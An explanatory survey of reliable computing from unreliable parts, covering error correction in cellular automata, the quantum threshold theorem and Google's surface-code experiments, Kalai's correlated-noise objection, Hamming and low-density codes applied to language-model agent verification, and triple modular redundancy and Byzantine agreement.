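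Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule in a simple design for a reliable computer, which repeats each cell of a one-dimensional machine across a two-dimensional slice. In every step, the cells first apply Toom's rule within their slice and then carry out the computation between slices. Experiments by Charles Bennett suggested that Toom's rule preserves a bit at fault rates up to about 5 per cent, whereas the best proof that Gács cites requires a rate of about one in ten million. The three-dimensional machine would also be hard to power and cool, because correcting errors produces heat in every cell, and cells in the middle of a solid block have no room for their own energy supply and cooling.

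Gács therefore designed machines with fewer dimensions, first one and then two. Their cells form colonies that act as larger and more reliable cells, which form still larger colonies, and so on. The program that maintains this organisation is stored in the same faulty cells, so it also has to repair itself. The one-dimensional machine disproved a conjecture that any noisy one-dimensional array eventually loses all information about its starting state.

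These machines still depend on faults being temporary and, in Gács's words, on faults that "do not conspire". A fault may change a cell's contents in any way, but the cell must follow its rule again in the next step.

### How far independence can be relaxed

The theorem in Gács's 1986 paper requires only that, for any given set of k operations, the probability that all of them fail is at most εᵏ. The faults need not be fully independent. The vulnerable gates in Pippenger and McCann's adversarial model also meet this condition. The condition is enough for many proofs because they list the sets of faults that could ruin the result and add up their probabilities. For example, a majority vote of three has three pairs whose joint failure would ruin it, so its error is at most 3ε², whether or not the faults are independent.

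The condition allows some correlations and forbids others. Take 1,000 gates and set ε to 0.01:

| How the gates fail | One given gate fails | Two given gates both fail, at worst | Ten given gates all fail, at worst | Meets the condition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit set by the condition | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻²⁰ | |
| Independently | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻²⁰ | Yes |
| Exactly one gate fails each time | 10⁻³ | 0 | 0 | Yes |
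| In 500 separate pairs, each sharing a power supply that fails independently | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻²⁰ | Yes |
| All together, one time in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | No |

In the last case, each gate fails 10,000 times less often than in the independent case, but sets of four gates, whose limit is 10⁻⁸, already violate the condition. The paired gates always fail together, yet they meet the condition because each power supply rarely fails and affects only two gates.

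If a shared cause with probability q disables m components, the condition requires an ε of at least the m-th root of q. When q is one in ten thousand, this minimum is 0.01 for pairs but about 0.4 for groups of ten, more than twice von Neumann's limit of 1/6. If the cause disables every component, the minimum approaches 1 as the machine grows, so adding components cannot help. The same is true over time, because a single permanent fault makes a component fail in every later operation.

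### The quantum threshold theorem

Quantum computers are now the most demanding test of these ideas. A *qubit*, their basic unit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Several qubits can be *entangled*, meaning their joint state isn't just a list of their separate states. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so engineers cannot make three copies of a qubit and take a majority vote. Instead they spread one *logical qubit* over many entangled physical qubits and repeatedly measure whether small groups of neighbours have the right parity. These checks reveal errors without revealing the stored information. In place of the vote, an ordinary computer program called a *decoder* uses the results to work out which errors probably happened.

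Several groups proved the quantum threshold theorem in the late 1990s. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that fault-tolerant quantum computation is possible if the noise rate is below some positive constant and the noise is sufficiently local and weakly correlated.

The most tested design is the *surface code*, which arranges the qubits in a square grid. Its size is given by a *distance* d, and it uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Roughly (d + 1)/2 faults in the right places can defeat the decoder. If p is the physical error rate and p* the threshold, the logical error rate is therefore roughly proportional to

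(p/p*)^((d + 1)/2).

Increasing d by two divides the logical error rate by about p*/p, a factor researchers call Λ. Below the threshold, Λ is greater than 1, so larger codes have lower logical error rates.

### Google's Willow processor

In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) tested this prediction on superconducting Willow chips. They compared surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 and found a Λ of 2.14. The largest code had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per cycle, a round of checks that takes about a microsecond. Its logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. In October 2026, *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* reported logical error suppression on an IBM processor too.

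To look for rarer faults, Google's team also ran a simpler code that corrects only one type of error and can therefore reach much lower error rates. With this code, the error rate fell by a factor of 8.4 each time the distance increased by two, but beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. Six large bursts occurred in 5.5 hours of operation, or about one every three billion cycles, and each disturbed about 30 neighbouring qubits for hundreds of cycles. If such a burst made all 30 qubits fail, the joint-fault condition would hold only with an ε of at least 0.48.

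An earlier Google processor had bursts of errors about every ten seconds, which kept its error rate at around 10⁻⁶. A change to the qubits' junctions removed most of the bursts, but the team didn't know what caused the rest. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, traced them to ionising radiation. Radiation hitting the chip sends vibrations through it that lower the frequencies of many qubits at once, by up to 3 megahertz for about a millisecond. A shift of one megahertz turns a qubit's phase through a full circle in a single cycle. The researchers ran an error-correcting code on one part of a chip while monitoring neighbouring qubits, and the code's error bursts coincided with phase errors in those qubits.

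How much a burst harms a code depends on the burst's length and strength. *Resilience of the surface code to error bursts* (2024) considers a processor with a background error rate of 0.1 per cent and a burst once a minute that raises the rate fifteenfold. Brief bursts of this kind would less than double the number of physical qubits needed for a very reliable logical qubit, because most qubits still work during the burst and the decoder can correct the errors. A burst that raises the error rate above the threshold for bursts is much more harmful.

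Fault rates also drift as the equipment and its surroundings change, which von Neumann expected. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*, Google Quantum AI and Google DeepMind (2025) used the code's error signals to train a program that continually adjusts more than a thousand control settings. When the researchers deliberately introduced drift, the program made the logical error rate 3.5 times as stable. With this and other improvements, the distance-7 code had a logical error rate of 0.077 per cent per cycle, about half the 2024 figure.

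Computing with logical qubits also requires "magic" states, which are hard to prepare accurately. Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic* that magic state cultivation reduces errors in these states about fortyfold on Willow. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*, the experiment used 54 of the chip's 105 qubits and reached an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

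In November 2026, Google reported a test for correlations between faults at different times. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes an experiment in which the parity checks have a known overall product, so the researchers can tell when the decoder is wrong. Repeating the checks for more cycles adds redundancy in time. If faults in different cycles were independent, each added cycle should reduce the error rate by the same factor. On the largest grid, the error rate fell by about half per cycle at first, but after roughly ten cycles it fell by only about 9 per cent per cycle. Based on the team's fitted curve, the error rate after 20 cycles was about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the initial trend would have given about 10⁻⁶.

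The cause was heat, which occasionally pushed a qubit into a high energy state that the normal reset didn't clear. The qubit then corrupted the neighbouring checks for many cycles in a row. A redesigned circuit suppressed this fault and reduced the error rate to at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ after 60 cycles, about a hundredth of the rate with the standard circuit. Radiation bursts then became the main limit on the error rate again.

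### Kalai's objection

The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued since 2005 that correlated noise may make large quantum computers impossible. In the current version of his conjecture, whenever two physical qubits are entangled, noise has some probability t of completely randomising both together. He expects t to be about as large as the corresponding error in a two-qubit gate.

Standard noise models predict much less correlation when two qubits become entangled through a third. Noise then affects both qubits in this way only if two gates fail, which has probability t². If t is 0.005, the standard models give a probability of 0.000025, while Kalai expects one close to 0.005.

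Kalai proved that correlations of this size between pairs would force many qubits to fail at once. Suppose that for every pair of qubits, noise hits neither with probability 1 − t, only the first with probability t/3, only the second with probability t/3, and both with probability t/3. Among n qubits, the average number hit is then 2tn/3, but the average number of pairs hit is about tn²/6. So many pairs are possible only if hits come in large groups. For a large machine, the probability that noise hits at least a share s of the qubits together, where s is below one half, is at least about

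t(1 − 2s) / (3(1 − s)).

With t = 0.01, there is at least a 0.22 per cent chance that a quarter of the qubits fail at once, however many there are. If the faults were independent and each qubit failed equally often, this would almost never happen in a large machine. The theorem is about probability rather than quantum physics, so it applies to any components whose faults follow this pattern.

Many physicists think such noise is implausible. One objection is that noise cannot depend on whether two qubits are entangled. Kalai replies that the physical processes that create entanglement may also create correlated noise. Another objection is that the accuracy of real circuits falls with the number of gates just as it would if errors were independent. Kalai answers that this accuracy measures only how often no error occurs, and gives little information about how many qubits an error affects.

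In reply, Preskill (2012) proved in *Sufficient condition on noise correlations for scalable quantum computing* that quantum computers can be scaled up despite correlated noise, provided that interactions weaken quickly enough as they involve more qubits or qubits farther apart. He also challenged sceptics to describe a world in which ordinary computers are possible but quantum computers are not. Kalai accepts the theorem but doubts that interactions in physical systems weaken that quickly. Kalai and Greg Kuperberg later proved that fault tolerance survives even some kinds of noise that spread like a disease. Kuperberg saw this result as an answer to Kalai's scepticism, but Kalai did not.

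The radiation bursts Google observed don't support the conjecture, because Kalai explicitly excludes cosmic rays from the mechanisms that might explain it. He proposes testing it with three or four qubits, by measuring whether indirect entanglement produces joint errors at a rate near t or t². He also suggests searching the records of error-correction experiments for rounds in which unusually many checks fail together.

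Larger surface codes would also help decide the question. Suppose Kalai's pair pattern holds for every pair in every cycle, with t = 0.005. Each cycle then has at least about a 0.11 per cent chance of losing a quarter of the qubits. If that loss randomises the logical qubit, the result is wrong half the time, so the logical error rate cannot fall much below 0.055 per cent. Google's best distance-7 code, at 0.077 per cent, is still above this limit. But if Λ stays at 2.14, a distance-15 code should reach about 0.004 per cent, well below it. Kalai himself gives a distance-15 surface code, with noise as low as fault tolerance requires, as an example of a state that may be physically impossible to create.

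## What error-correcting codes add to simple repetition

The surface code relies on parity checks because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Ordinary bits are easy to copy, but engineers still protect most stored and transmitted data with parity checks because they correct more errors than repetition does for the same number of extra bits.

### From voting to parity checks

An *error-correcting code* turns a message into a longer string of bits, called a *codeword*. The decoder then looks for the codeword that differs from the received string in the fewest places, as Wolfram Science's *Error-correcting codes* describes. A majority vote over three copies of a bit does this for the *repetition code*, which has two codewords, 000 and 111. If 101 arrives, it differs from 111 in one place and from 000 in two, so the decoder returns 1, the majority bit.

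The *Hamming distance* between two strings is the number of places where they differ. If every two codewords are at least d apart, the decoder can correct up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down, because the damaged string is still closer to the right codeword than to any other. Three copies of a bit give a distance of 3, so the decoder can correct one wrong bit.

The distance is named after Richard Hamming, who found cheaper codes with the same protection. In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950), he explains that he came to the problem through large computing machines, which had to perform a great many operations without a single error in the end result. His (7,4) code sends four data bits in a string of seven. The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the other three positions hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

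- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1011 become the codeword 0110011. If position 6 flips in transit, 0110001 arrives. Group 1 contains two 1s, so its check passes. Group 2 contains three and group 4 contains one, so both checks fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error. This works because Hamming put each position in the groups whose numbers add up to it. Three checks have eight possible outcomes, one for each of the seven error positions and one for "no error".

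Triple repetition encodes four data bits in twelve and can correct one error in each triple. The Hamming code needs only seven bits but is slightly less reliable. If each bit flips with probability 0.01, the Hamming code fails to recover a four-bit message about 0.20 per cent of the time, and triple repetition about 0.12 per cent.

The Hamming code cannot correct two flipped bits. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, so the decoder flips position 5, which was correct. The result has three wrong bits and passes every check.

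### Shannon's theorem

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that better codes exist for any noisy channel. Every channel has a *capacity*, and data can travel at any rate up to that capacity with as few errors as the sender likes. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in a memoir of the coding theorist Peter Elias, calls this the cornerstone of information theory. For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p, the capacity is

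1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

message bits per transmitted bit. At p = 0.1 this is 0.53, so a good enough code needs fewer than two transmitted bits per message bit, however long the message is and however small the acceptable error.

Repetition does far worse. It needs 31 copies of each bit to send a million bits over this channel with less than a 1 per cent chance of any error, and 45 copies to send a billion. The number of copies keeps growing with the length of the message, so the rate falls towards zero.

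Long codes do better than repetition because the fraction of bits that flip varies less over a long block. If each bit has a 10% chance of flipping, about 1,000 of 10,000 transmitted bits will flip, and hardly ever more than 1,100, so the code only has to keep its codewords distinguishable after roughly that many errors. Repetition divides the same bits into small groups, each of which must be decoded correctly on its own. The more groups there are, the higher the fraction of flipped bits in the worst one is likely to be.

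Shannon's proof didn't provide a practical decoder. A message of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible codewords, far too many to compare with the received string. Gallager (1963), in the book *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, named the equipment and computing time needed for decoding as the main obstacle to using the theorem. His solution was to keep the checks sparse. Gallager (1962), a paper of the same title, defined the codes so that each bit belongs to a small fixed number of checks, at least three, and each check covers a small fixed number of bits, however long the codeword. The decoder can then work with the few bits in each check instead of comparing whole codewords.

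### Missing answers and wrong answers

A *flip* is a wrong symbol that the receiver can't distinguish from a correct one. An *erasure* is a missing symbol whose position the receiver knows. A language model that times out or declines to answer produces an erasure, while one that confidently gives a wrong answer produces a flip.

Erasures are easier to correct than flips because the decoder knows which bits are missing. With three copies of a bit, repetition can correct two erasures but only one flip. In general, a code with distance d can correct d − 1 erasures. The Hamming code fails when positions 3 and 6 flip, but it can recover both if they are erased. The decoder recovers position 6 from check 4, which doesn't cover position 3, and then recovers position 3 from check 1. A channel that erases a tenth of its bits has capacity 0.9, compared with 0.53 for one that flips a tenth.

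Low-density codes can repair erasures in the same way. Any check with exactly one missing bit supplies it, which may leave another check with only one missing bit, and so on. Suppose each bit belongs to three checks, each check covers six bits, and the channel erases a share ε of them. Let x be the probability that a bit is still missing when one of its checks needs it. Another check can supply the bit only if its five other bits are present, which has probability (1 − x)⁵. The bit stays missing if the channel erased it and neither of its two other checks can supply it, so each round replaces x with

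ε(1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

With ε = 0.40, repeating this drives x to zero and the decoder recovers essentially all the bits. With ε = 0.45, the process stalls with about 32 per cent of the bits missing. The threshold is about 0.43, fairly close to the limit of 0.5 for any code that sends two bits per message bit. This calculation, called *density evolution*, is accurate for long codes with random connections, where the checks around a bit rarely share other bits.

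### Why computations are harder to encode

In Shannon's problem, a message has to pass unchanged through a noisy channel, and the encoder and decoder never fail. In a computer built from noisy gates, the encoder and decoder can fail too, and the gates have to compute on the data while it is encoded.

Combining two Hamming codewords position by position gives the codeword for the right answer with some operations but not others. For example, the codewords 0110011 and 1100110 stand for the data 1011 and 0110. Combining them with "exclusive or" gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ, gives 1010101, the codeword for the right answer, 1101. Combining them with "and" gates gives 0100010, but the codeword for the right answer is 0101010. Position 4 is wrong although no gate failed. The decoder can fix that, but it can correct only one error, so a gate failure in any other position would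 make it decode to the wrong answer. Repetition avoids this problem, because 111 "and" 000 gives 000, a valid codeword.

Elias showed in 1958 that the difficulty extends beyond Hamming's code. He assumed a perfect encoder and decoder, with noise only in the gates between them. For "exclusive or", he could use efficient codes, as in communication. But for operations such as "and" and "or", applied position by position to separately coded inputs, the rate had to fall towards zero as the error target became stricter, as it does with repetition.

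Shmuel Winograd and Jack Cowan found a way around this in a 1963 book. Each of their units reads many coded lines and does part of the work for several operations at once, much as Verbeek's highly connected neurons did. This allows reliable computing at a fixed rate, but only if a unit's fault rate doesn't rise with its complexity. That assumption is hard to defend if engineers have to build the complex units from small noisy gates.

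Codes do help with particular kinds of computation. Yang, Grover and Kar studied computations made up only of "exclusive or" operations in *Computing Linear Transformations with Unreliable Components* (2015). Even when every gate is noisy, their coded design keeps the error below a small constant at any problem size, and for large enough problems it needs fewer operations than the uncoded design. Pippenger also proved that almost all logical functions need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy, rather than the logarithmic factor of von Neumann's bundles. But almost all functions of n inputs need around 2ⁿ/n gates even without noise, so we can conclude little from this about the functions people usually want to compute, which need far fewer gates.

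Memory is the main exception, because stored data are not supposed to change. In *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), Michael Taylor describes a memory that holds codewords of a low-density code in noisy registers, while noisy gates regularly recompute each bit from its parity checks. Because each check covers only a few bits, the circuitry needed to correct one bit does not grow with the memory. In one of Taylor's examples, every component fails once in a billion operations, and the error rate of a stored bit settles at about two in a billion. Nearly all of those errors come from the register and the last gate that wrote to it. Von Neumann found the same limit for an ordinary output line.

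The redundancy therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the memory, according to *An information theoretical framework for analysis and design*. Taylor obtained this result and Kuznetsov refined it. Gács notes that Kuznetsov's version can store, for an exponentially long time, a number of bits proportional to the number of registers. Taylor's companion paper, *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), describes how such memories can survive parts that fail independently at each use. They can also survive permanent failures if someone periodically replaces the broken parts. Without replacement, broken parts accumulate until no code can correct the resulting errors.

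### Checks for the parts of an answer

Choosing the most frequent answer among several language model samples is decoding a repetition code. A more efficient scheme would need something like parity checks, which here would be tests that relate different parts of an answer. *SERC* (2026) tries this on factual text by splitting a model's output into small claims and running a sparse set of checks on them, modelled on low-density codes. It did better than an earlier self-checking method in tests on biographies and on questions that invite common misconceptions.

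*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) develops the analogy into a mathematical theory. It divides a task into *subclaims*, such as the steps of a proof, and treats each subclaim as a bit, either valid or flawed. One agent examines each subclaim, and verifiers test small groups of them. The agents and verifiers exchange results over several rounds.

The theory has three kinds of fault, all erasures. An agent may abstain, a verifier may time out, and a message between the two may get lost. A *forcing rule* determines what each verifier can contribute. For a given subclaim, the rule tries both values, "valid" and "flawed", and keeps those that fit the verifier's result and everything already settled about the rest of the group. The subclaim is settled if only one value remains and stays open if both do.

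A parity check determines whether a subclaim is true exactly when all the others in its group are known. But most real verifiers are closer to an "and" gate, since a group passes only if every part is valid. A pass therefore shows that every part is valid. A failure shows only that at least one part is invalid, and it identifies that part only if all the others are already known to be valid.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik illustrate this with a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

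| Step | Claim | Truth | Verdict of the step's own agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | n = 2k for some integer k | valid | valid |
| 2 | m = 2j for some integer j | valid | valid |
| 3 | n + m = 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1) | flawed | abstains |
| 4 | 2(k + j + 1) is even, so n + m is even | valid | abstains |

Three verifiers each test a group of steps. Steps 1 and 4 pass their test, so step 4 is valid. Steps 1, 2 and 3 fail theirs, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, the flaw must be in step 3. The verifier for steps 2, 3 and 4 times out, but its result isn't needed. The system has a verdict on all four steps even though two agents abstained.

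Small changes make this fail. Step 3 stays open if the verifier for steps 1, 2 and 3 also times out, or if that verifier works but its message to step 3 is lost. If the agent for step 2 also abstains, the failed group contains two open steps, so the rule doesn't identify the flawed one. Restoring the third verifier wouldn't help, because its group also contains both steps.

Steps 2 and 3 then form a *stopping set*, a group of open subclaims that no available check can reduce, however many more rounds the agents run. Resolving them takes a new check that separates them. A test of steps 1 and 2 alone would pass and settle step 2, so the earlier failure would have to come from step 3. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that if the added checks work and can separate every stopping set up to a given size, no stopping set of that size or smaller remains.

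For large networks they use density evolution. The low-density code with a threshold of 0.43 is a special case of their model, with parity checks and no faults in verifiers or messages. In general, they define the threshold as the highest fault rate at which the share of open subclaims stays below a chosen target. The target usually has to be above zero, because parity checks are the only yes-or-no tests that always settle the last unknown in a group. For example, when an "and" test fails and one part is already known to be flawed, the failure gives no information about the other parts.

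This leaves some subclaims unsettled even when verifiers and messages are perfect. Suppose 70 per cent of subclaims are valid, each belongs to three "and" tests, and each test covers four subclaims. If the agent for a valid subclaim abstains, a test can settle that subclaim only by passing. The test passes only if the other three subclaims are valid, which has probability 0.7³, or 0.343. The probability that all three tests fail to settle it is therefore 0.657³, about 28 per cent, and further rounds don't help.

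The kind of fault also matters. In a network with parity checks whose agents abstain 40 per cent of the time, adding a 10 per cent rate of lost messages leaves 33 per cent of subclaims open, while adding the same rate of verifier timeouts leaves 15 per cent. Simulated networks of up to 5,000 subclaims agreed closely with the formulas, except when the connections contained many short loops, which raised the share left open to as much as 4.7 times the prediction. The simulations ran the mathematical model with random erasures and used no language model. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also describe how existing proof-writing and programming systems might fit the theory, but say that these comparisons are not empirical validation.

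### When the answers are wrong instead of missing

The theory assumes that every result that gets through is correct. The paper says the theory does not cover confidently wrong messages or correlated failures, such as two agents that run on the same language model failing on the same subclaim. The paper also defines "correct" relative to the verifier, so a program that passes an incomplete set of tests counts as correct even if it has a bug. It recommends auditing a sample of results and using the theory only if the share of wrong ones is negligible compared with the reliability target.

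In the proof example, suppose the agent for step 3 wrongly calls it valid and the agent for step 2 abstains. The test of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and steps 1 and 3 appear valid, so the forcing rule marks step 2 as flawed. The final verdicts are consistent with every test, but the flaw is in step 3.

Logical rules can be poor at catching such flips. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) treats a language model's yes-or-no answers as noisy bits and the logical relations between them as the code. In one case, the model decides which records in a database describe the same thing. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C, so two yeses and a no are inconsistent.

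If records A, B and C all match and the model gets one pair wrong, its three answers are inconsistent, which reveals an error. But changing any one of the answers would make them consistent. A decoder that picks one of these changes at random fixes the error one time in three and otherwise leaves two wrong answers, for an average of 1.33 wrong answers. Without decoding, only one answer would be wrong. If none of the records match and the model's only mistake is to say that A matches B, its answers are consistent, so no decoder can detect the error from them.

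Gui and Shen mainly study systems that ask fewer questions by inferring some answers from earlier ones. If such a system receives a correct answer that A matches B and a wrong answer that B doesn't match C, it infers without asking that A doesn't match C, so one error becomes two, again with no inconsistency. For a large set of matching records, the order of the questions determines how far a single error spreads. Comparing every record with one chosen record first keeps the average damage below twice that of asking every question. With a random order, the damage grows roughly with the cube root of the number of records.

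Hamming chose his three groups so that any two codewords would differ in at least three places. Nobody designed the rule about matching records for that purpose, and some of its valid patterns differ in only one place. A code designer can add whatever constraints the error rate requires, but the designer of an agent system has only the constraints already in the task. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik point out that the agent system's designer can still choose which of those to test.

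Some claims have no easy test. Yeung (2026), in *Coding Agents for Coding Theory*, describes five weeks of using a language model agent to search for large sets of four-letter words that stay far apart in edit distance. Such sets are error-correcting codes. A program could check any set the agent found by measuring the distances. But when the agent recorded that one class of symmetric sets contained none larger than 112 words, nothing checked that conclusion, and it ruled out further search. A second session ran the same search with a better method and found a set of 120. An earlier mistake of the same kind had wasted three weeks.

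## Reliability models and service records of redundant machines

Error-correcting codes protect stored data with little redundancy, but engineers still mostly protect computation by running several copies and taking a vote. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) wrote that the only other way they knew to make a computer reliable was to build it from reliable parts.

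### How good the voter has to be

Reliability engineers usually work with R, the probability that a module gets through a whole mission without failing. If three copies fail independently and a single voter works with probability Rᵥ, triple modular redundancy succeeds with probability

Rᵥ(3R² − 2R³).

For module reliability R = 0.9, triplication beats a single module only if the voter's reliability Rᵥ is above 0.9/0.972, or about 0.926. In general, Rᵥ must exceed 1/(3R − 2R²). This threshold is lowest at R = 0.75, where it is 8/9, so if the voter fails more than one time in nine, triplication is less reliable than a single module for every value of R.

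For very good modules, the voter only has to be slightly more reliable than a module for the system to break even. At R = 0.99, the voter's reliability must be at least 0.9903, but breaking even gains nothing over a single module. With a perfect voter, a system of three such modules fails in about 3 of 10,000 missions. A voter that fails once in a thousand missions raises that to about 13 in 10,000, and the voter then causes most of the system's failures.

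### A shorter average life and a safer short mission

Von Neumann's gates recover from a fault by the next operation. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, studied parts that stay broken. If a module fails at a constant rate and has a mean life of T, it survives to time t with probability e^(−t/T). Putting this into the formula, with a perfect voter, gives

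3e^(−2t/T) − 2e^(−3t/T)

for the triplicated machine.

| Length of mission | One module survives | Triplicated machine survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 T | 0.990 | 0.9997 |
| 0.1 T | 0.905 | 0.975 |
| 0.69 T | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| T | 0.368 | 0.306 |
| 2T | 0.135 | 0.050 |

The triplicated machine has a shorter mean life than a single module, which lasts T on average. With three modules running, the average wait for a failure is T/3. Two modules then remain, and the average wait for one of them to fail is T/2. The one module still working is not a majority, so the machine lasts T/3 + T/2 = 5T/6 on average.

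Yet on a mission of 0.01 T, a triplicated machine fails about 34 times less often than one module. Mean life is a poor guide here because much of a single module's mean comes from modules that keep working long after the mission ends. Triplication suits machines that run short missions or that technicians can repair. Lyons and Vanderkulk note that, with modified voters, technicians could replace a broken module while the computer kept running.

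### Triplicated voters

A computer that has to run for its mean life has a reliability of 0.368, and the table shows that triplicating it as a single block lowers that figure. Lyons and Vanderkulk instead divided the computer into m smaller modules, triplicated each one and took a vote among the copies. Each module is much more reliable than the whole computer, so it falls in the range where voting helps. With perfect voters, 60 modules raise the computer's reliability to 0.95.

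Real voters fail, so each copy of the next module gets its own voter. If one voter breaks, it spoils the input to only one copy, and the next set of voters outvotes that copy's output. Mathematically, a voter's failure counts as a failure of the module it feeds. If each voter has a reliability of 0.999, the same computer needs 67 modules instead of 60 to reach a reliability of 0.95, and 3.2 times as much equipment as a computer without redundancy.

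Reliability peaks at 0.988, when the computer is divided into 1,000 modules. At that point a module is as likely to fail as its voter, which roughly means that they are the same size. The machine is therefore six times as large as the original, and half of it is voters. Dividing the computer into more modules lowers its reliability, eventually towards zero.

Lyons and Vanderkulk also found a case in which copying a part reduces reliability. A timing generator sends pulses to every module in a computer. Suppose the designer uses three generators without voters after them, and each generator drives one copy of every module. When one generator fails, every trio of modules loses a copy at once, and any later failure among the remaining copies is fatal. If all the generators are equally reliable, a single generator driving every copy is better for missions longer than about a fifth of the mean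 life that the modules would have together without redundancy.

No later vote can correct an error in the final one. A rocket nozzle can point in only one direction, so something has to turn three outputs into one movement. Three motors could push on the same shaft, so that two working motors overpower a faulty one, but the shaft itself must not break. Electronic Design's *Redundancy Promises High Reliability* describes the Courier communications satellite, which had redundant systems but stopped working after launch because the mechanism that selected between two of them failed. Designers can at least make the last element simple, since a shaft or a switch is much easier to make reliable than a computer.

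### Failures with a shared cause

All this arithmetic assumes the modules fail independently. The usual correction is the *beta-factor model*, which attributes a fixed share of each module's failures to causes that disable every copy. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, contamination, miscalibration and bad maintenance among the typical causes. Engineers call this kind of failure a common-cause failure, and it is the same as the common-mode failure of the three clocks.

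Let q be the probability that a module fails and b the shared fraction. The shared cause then occurs with probability bq, and each module fails by itself with probability (1 − b)q. With a perfect voter and a small q, three modules fail with probability of about

bq + 3(1 − b)²q².

Suppose q is 0.01 and a tenth of failures are shared. The shared part is 0.001 and the independent part about 0.00024, for a total of about 0.0012. If all the failures were independent, the total would be about 0.0003. More copies reduce only the independent part:

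| Copies | All failures independent | One tenth of failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.00124 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.00100 |

The failure probability cannot fall below bq, so redundancy can improve on one module by at most a factor of 1/b, which is ten here. Reducing the shared fraction b from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the failure probability of three modules to about 0.0004, which no number of extra copies could achieve with b at a tenth.

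As modules improve, shared causes account for a larger fraction of system failures, because the probability of failure from independent faults falls with the square of q, while the probability of failure from shared causes falls only in proportion to q. At q = 0.01, the system fails from a shared cause about four times as often as from independent faults. At q = 0.0001, it does so about 400 times as often.

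PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes that the model assumes a shared cause always disables every module in the group. This hardly matters for three modules, since losing two already loses the vote. The assumption can be too pessimistic for larger groups, and a risk handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also lists models with separate parameters for causes that disable two modules, three modules and so on. The nuclear industry has done much of this work, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the industry's first guideline to 1975.

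Estimating b is difficult. Engineers usually take it from records of similar equipment and assume that the ratio carries over to the new machine. That assumption is reasonable for pumps of the same type in similar plants, but much weaker for a new design.

### Faults that look different to different voters

A system with independent modules and perfect voters can still fail if the modules start from different inputs. A component has a *Byzantine fault* when it gives different information to different receivers. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that three computers cannot tolerate every kind of fault in one of them, as engineers had generally assumed they could.

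Suppose computers A, B and C each have a sensor reading to share. C is faulty, and it sends the value 1 to A and 2 to B. A and B then tell each other what they received, so A has a 1 from C and a report from B that C sent 2. But A would have the same messages if C were healthy and B were misreporting, and in that case A should use C's value of 1. Since A cannot tell the two cases apart, it has to use 1 in both. By the same reasoning, B has to use 2. The two healthy computers therefore work from different inputs, and a vote on the outputs may produce no majority even though only one computer is faulty.

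A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. C sends its reading to A, B and D, and each of them passes on what it received to the other two. If C is faulty, the other three still hold the same three values, so they reach the same result by taking the majority, or an agreed default if there is no majority. If C works and B is faulty, A and D each hold two correct copies of C's reading and at most one false copy.

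To tolerate f faults, a system needs at least 3f + 1 computers. The counting rule in the procedure of Pease and colleagues shows why. Out of n computers, a value is safe to accept if more than (n + f)/2 of them support it. Any two groups of that size have more than f members in common, so they share at least one working computer and cannot support different values. The faulty computers may send nothing, so the n − f working ones must be able to form such a group by themselves. This is possible only if n − f is greater than (n + f)/2, which means n must be greater than 3f. Pease and colleagues also proved that no procedure can work with fewer computers.

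The exchange takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly. For a single value, the last round alone takes 6 messages with four computers and one fault, 120 with seven computers and two faults, and 3,024 with ten computers and three faults.

Signatures reduce the number of computers needed. If each computer attaches a code to its messages that no other computer can produce, a faulty one can still send a false reading of its own or fail to pass on a message, but it cannot alter what another computer sent. The working computers can then agree no matter how many others are faulty. They must still outnumber the faulty ones to win a majority vote on the final output, so tolerating f faulty computers takes 2f + 1 in total, the figure in a note accompanying Pease and colleagues' paper. The signature can be simple if it only has to guard against random malfunctions. Lamport and colleagues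 describe a scheme in which the computer multiplies the message by a secret odd number and keeps the last binary digits of the product. With 32 digits, a random error produces a valid signature about once in four billion tries.

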